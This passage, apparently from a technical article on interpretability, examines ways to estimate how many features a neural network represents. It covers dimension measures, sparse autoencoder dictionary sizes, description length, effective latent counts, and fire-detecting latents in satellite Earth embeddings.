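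This reply makes it likely that the results one layer passes to another are represented as directions. It doesn't show that all of a model's knowledge is represented this way, since some may exist only in the weights that transform the vectors. M could then be well defined for the features in the vectors and still leave out the knowledge that is only in the weights.

Smith answers that the question is empirical. He argues that the strong version seems to predict that large enough dictionaries will converge on one set of features, perhaps with a sudden change in their error curves. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The persistent directions in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries are some evidence of convergence, but not on a complete set. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and said that the strong hypothesis "is wrong". He still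 considers sparse autoencoders useful approximations for exploring a model, but not a way to find its true variables.

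## Estimating the number from data

A researcher can apply a formula to a model's vectors and get a number even if no complete list of features exists. The simplest formulas measure only how the vectors are spread out. They ignore sparsity, and in principle none of them can return more than d.

### Measures that count dimensions

The participation ratio uses the variances λ1 to λd along the principal components:

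PR = (λ1 + λ2 + ... + λd)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ... + λd²)

The participation ratio equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Common features dominate it. Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and one appears in 10% of inputs and the other in 1%. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.0099, so the ratio is 1.2 rather than 2.

Parallel analysis counts the principal components that stand out from noise. The analyst shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs, which removes the correlations between coordinates, and runs PCA on the result. A component of the real data counts if its variance is larger than that of the corresponding component of the shuffled data. The count depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in most embedding spaces. If the analyst first rotates the data so that the principal components become the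 axes, the count is zero because the coordinates are already uncorrelated and shuffling has no correlations to remove.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates it takes to describe small movements within the data. A common estimator compares the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r1, with the distance to its second nearest, r2. For n points it is

n / (sum of log(r2/r1) over all points)

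In a space with more dimensions, the number of neighbours grows faster with distance, so r2 tends to be closer to r1 and the estimate is higher. A circle of months has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it spans a plane and contains twelve months. For sparse features of varying strength, intrinsic dimension measures k rather than M. An input with five active features can move in five directions without activating any other feature, however many features the model has.

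None of these measures finds the three headline topics at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Suppose each topic appears independently in 10% of headlines, with varying strength.

| Measure | Result for three topics | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2 | The variance is the same in every direction of the plane |
| Parallel analysis | 0, apart from chance | The two coordinates are uncorrelated |
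| Intrinsic dimension | 1 near most headlines | Most headlines with any topic have only one, so they lie on three lines |

Even a measure that uses the feature directions can end up counting dimensions instead of features. Shi and colleagues describe feature capacity, the share of a dimension that each feature gets. For unit vectors, it is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared inner products with all features, including itself. The capacities can never add up to more than d. Each of the three headline topics gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, for a total of 2.

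An estimate that can exceed d therefore has to start from a dictionary, and somebody has to choose the dictionary's size.

### Choosing the size by agreement

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, looked for a way to find the right size without knowing the true directions. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes their tests on artificial data. The data came from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some directions were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together.

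With a suitable penalty on total activation, dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of latents recovered nearly all the directions. An oversized dictionary therefore did little harm, but good recovery didn't reveal the true number either. The researchers proposed three signs of the right size:

- Dead latents almost never appeared in dictionaries with at most 512 latents. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong.
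- If the dictionary was large enough, there was a range of penalties over which the loss hardly changed. Recovery was good in this range.
- Dictionaries of the right size should agree best with larger ones.

To measure agreement, they took each direction in the smaller dictionary and found its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the larger one. They then averaged these values:

agreement = (1/m) Σ maxⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)

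where a1 to am are the directions in the smaller dictionary and the bⱼ are those in the larger one. The reasoning is that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Conjecture reports that agreement did peak near the right size on the artificial data. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the experiments on artificial data and mentions two other replications.

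This argument assumes that a dictionary that is too small learns mixtures of features. If it learns the most common features correctly, as the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts, larger dictionaries will contain the same directions, and its agreement with them can be almost perfect even if it has far fewer than M latents.

The three signs also failed to give a consistent answer for a real six-layer language model with 256 dimensions. Dictionaries of different sizes never agreed well, and the loss did not clearly indicate the right size. No dead latents appeared even in the largest dictionaries. If dead latents appear once a dictionary has more latents than the model has features, the model would have more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The researchers called this very weak evidence. One of them later regretted publishing the number because many people had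 read too much into it, and suspected that they had not trained the dictionaries for long enough.

The same author also found that they had mistakenly divided the penalty by the number of latents, so it became weaker as the dictionaries grew. A weaker penalty leaves fewer latents dead, which may be why no dead latents appeared.

Dead latents can also make the estimate too low. Most latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, yet the dictionary had no latents for many London boroughs.

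### Description length

Another approach charges a dictionary for its size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending vectors to someone who already has a copy of it. For each active latent, the sender has to specify which latent it is and how strongly it fires. If each strength takes B bits, the number of bits per vector is at most about

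k (B + log₂ m)

A larger dictionary can reach the same accuracy with fewer active latents, but each active latent takes more bits to specify. The best dictionary is the one with the shortest description among those that reach a chosen accuracy.

The next table applies the formula to GPT-2 with B = 7.

| Description of a vector | Active numbers (k) | Dictionary size (m) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
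| The 768 original coordinates | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row. They seem to have multiplied 7 by log₂ m = 1,999 instead of adding them. The autoencoder still gives the shortest description, but its advantage over an extremely large dictionary is much smaller than they report. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because, as they acknowledge, it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

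Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They trained dictionaries with different values of m and k to the same reconstruction error and rounded the activations to about five bits, which hardly changed the error. They calculated each description's length from how often each latent took each value. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and short fragments, while large dictionaries with few active latents learned whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging because strokes are reusable parts of digits, but nobody knows the true number of features in these images. They also report that earlier work by Bricken and others found a similar turning point at the correct number of features in artificial data.

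Description length can also determine whether a combination of features should have its own latent. It takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to report whether a latent with probability p is active. Suppose that tennis and cooking each appear in 10% of headlines, always with strength 1. With one latent per topic, the description takes 2 H(0.1), or 0.94 bits per headline. The alternative has three latents, for tennis alone, cooking alone and both together.

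| Headlines with both topics | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent topics) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third latent starts to shorten the description when about 2.5% of headlines involve both topics. A penalty on the number of active latents would always favour adding it, so description length is better at preventing needless splitting. But the number of latents that gives the shortest description still depends on how often the topics coincide, even if the model's two features stay the same.

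For large language models, the shortest description may require a larger dictionary than any trained so far. With about a million latents (2²⁰) and k = 32, the formula gives 32 × 27 = 864 bits. According to the error curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, a dictionary twice as large would reach the same error with k = 25, or 25 × 28 = 700 bits. The description keeps getting shorter up to 16 million latents, the largest size they trained.

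The result also depends on the accuracy the experimenter requires. A circle took 4, 10 or 23 directions at three tolerances, and description length can't determine which tolerance is right. Description length also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which are negligible only if the code is used for very many vectors.

### An effective number of latents

Instead of choosing the right m, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight each latent by how much the dictionary uses it. They add up a latent's activations over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

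F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where the logarithm is natural. F equals the number of latents if all shares are equal, and it is lower if they are unequal. For shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the sum is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.04 before rounding, and exp(1.04) is 2.8.

| Shares of total activation | Latents | Effective number (F) |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3 | 3.0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 25% each, after the largest latent splits in two | 4 | 4.0 |
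| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 | 1.1 |

The participation ratio is calculated similarly from variances. F uses latents instead of principal components, so its upper limit is m rather than d. F is still sensitive to splitting, as the third row shows, where dividing one latent into two raises F from 2.8 to 4.

F is easier to defend as a measure of how evenly a dictionary spreads its activation over its latents than as a count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. This is hard to accept literally, because three independent topics need three perpendicular directions to avoid interference, however rare two of them are, and F is only 1.1 in the last row.

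The first test of the method used 100 tiny networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons. The degree of superposition estimated from dictionaries had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. This shows that the estimate rises and falls with superposition, but the estimated values could still be wrong.

They then checked whether F depends on dictionary size, using networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. The dictionaries had between 32 and 1,024 latents. With a penalty of at least 0.1 on total activation, the count levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing across the sizes tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 was too strong and suppressed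 the features.

Because it levels off, the count is better behaved than the raw number of latents. But Bereska and colleagues regard a penalty of 0.1 as adequate partly because the count levels off there, so the plateau can't independently confirm that the penalty is right. They also say that absolute counts vary with the settings and that only comparisons under identical settings are meaningful. For example, they found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to 50%.

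They make a possible exception for very constrained tasks. They examined small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some trained normally and others compiled directly from a program. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, although the compiled model for reversing had 45 dimensions. When they compressed the models to fewer dimensions than these values of F, F fell along with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. So F seems to have matched the number of dimensions the tasks required. But these models did not store more features than dimensions, so the test is weak evidence about whether F would be right when M is larger than d.

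For one layer of the smallest Pythia model, about 21,000 latents fired and F was 5,600. A graph in the same paper shows a value of about 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer. F also treats latents as independent, so two latents that always fire together count separately. Bereska and colleagues suggest counting only latents that separate from each other as dictionaries grow, but leave this for future work.

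### Counting latents that match outside records

An independent record of what happened can show whether a latent corresponds to something real. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, used such records to test latents for fires, felled forests, landslides and crops. They studied two models that summarise a year of satellite observations for every ten-metre square of land, Tessera with 128 numbers per square and Google's AlphaEarth with 64.

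For Tessera, they trained TopK dictionaries with m = 1,024 and k = 16, without using any records. To find latents for fire, they calculated each latent's contrast, which is its average activation on burned land minus its average on nearby unburned land. A latent passed if its contrast was above a threshold in the year after the fire, low in all earlier years, and much weaker by the third year. For the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, 32 latents passed.

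Young and Keshav then applied these 32 latents to 207 other large fires in the western United States. They counted a fire as correctly dated if the average contrast of the 32 latents was highest in the year after the fire. This was true of 89% of the fires, compared with a median of 14% for random sets of 32 latents from the same dictionary. Across all regions and types of disturbance, latents selected the same way correctly dated 85% of the events not used to select them.

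This is strong evidence that the latents carry information about fire. Removing their contributions from the embeddings also reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for burned land by 19 percentage points, while removing random latents had almost no effect. But the number of fire latents is much harder to determine. The threshold for selecting latents was 29 times the median contrast of the dictionary's active latents. The next table shows the results when Young and Keshav varied this multiple and tested the selected latents on the same 207 fires.

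| Threshold, as a multiple of typical contrast | Latents that pass | Fires dated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 7.25 | 74 | 88% |
| 14.5 | 62 | 89% |
| 29 | 32 | 89% |
| 58 | 11 | 89% |
| 116 | 4 | 84% |

Changing the threshold reduced the number of latents from 74 to 4 while accuracy stayed between 84% and 89%, so accuracy is almost no help in choosing a count. The most extreme case was landslides after heavy rain, where the count fell from 55 to 2, and those two latents were enough to date all 71 landslide areas correctly. The threshold mattered less for wildfires in the southeastern United States, where 14 or 15 latents passed at every setting.

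A threshold can also determine whether the count seems to level off as dictionaries grow. Young and Keshav trained dictionaries with 4 to 64 times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions (512 to 8,192 latents for Tessera). The typical contrast fell about 50-fold over this range, probably because a larger dictionary with the same k spreads the active places over more latents, so each latent fires on less land and has a lower average activation.

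Suppose the typical contrast is 1 in the smallest dictionary and about 0.02 in the largest. A fixed threshold of 13.8 is then 13.8 times the typical contrast in the smallest dictionary and about 660 times in the largest, so it is much stricter in the largest.

In four settings covering both embedding models and three values of k, the researchers counted the latents that passed a threshold and whose contrast peaked in the year after the fire. With the fixed threshold, the largest dictionary had no more of these latents than the smallest in three settings, and 1.6 times as many in the fourth. With a threshold of 29 times each dictionary's own typical contrast, the count grew in all four. Whether the number of fire features appears to have mostly levelled off or to be still growing therefore depends on the choice of threshold.

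Young and Keshav prefer the rescaled threshold and describe feature counts as "instrument-relative". But the rescaled threshold also affects the count, because in the largest dictionary it is about 23 times lower than the fixed one and so admits much weaker latents. Some of the growth could also come from feature splitting, since several narrow latents for fire would all peak in the right year.

Changing the random seed changes the individual fire latents more than it changes the group as a whole. Five dictionaries trained with different seeds each had 25 to 38 fire latents and dated 84% to 92% of the fires correctly. The median cosine between a fire latent and its best match under another seed was 0.63, so most of these latents would fail the usual matching threshold of 0.7. But the average direction of the fire latents was almost the same across seeds, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.96. The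 embedding may therefore have one reproducible fire direction, or a small reproducible subspace, that each dictionary splits into different latents.

Crops needed fewer latents than fires. In the dictionary for Iowa, the same latent was best for corn in 99 of 100 areas. Counting latents would give 32 features for fire and one for corn, although a person might call each a single property.

Comparing counts between models can still be useful when the procedure is the same. Young and Keshav applied the same screen to Tessera and AlphaEarth, using 21 small fires in the southeastern United States, and found 15 fire latents in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. In the raw embeddings, the difference between burned and unburned land after such fires was typically 1.56 times its largest earlier value in Tessera, but only 1.09 times in AlphaEarth. The difference in counts therefore reflects a real difference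 between the models, even though 15 is not the true number of fire features in Tessera.

### What a reported count must state

Two counts are comparable only if they come from the same procedure, so anyone reporting a count has to describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

| What to state | For the 32 fire latents |
|---|---|
| Data | Tessera embeddings of the area around the Dixie Fire |
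| Active latents (k) | 16 |
| Dictionary size (m) | 1,024 |
| Matching rule | High contrast in the year after the fire, low contrast before it, and a marked decline by the third year |
| Threshold | 29 times the median contrast of active latents |
| Seeds | Five seeds gave between 25 and 38 latents |
| Null baseline | Random sets of 32 latents dated 14% of other fires correctly, compared with 89% |

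When a procedure has an error tolerance, as description length does, the tolerance has to be reported too. The null baseline in the table tests whether the latents carry information about fire, but not whether 32 latents are more than would pass the screen by chance. To test the count, one could apply the same screen to random patches of unburned land and report how many latents pass.
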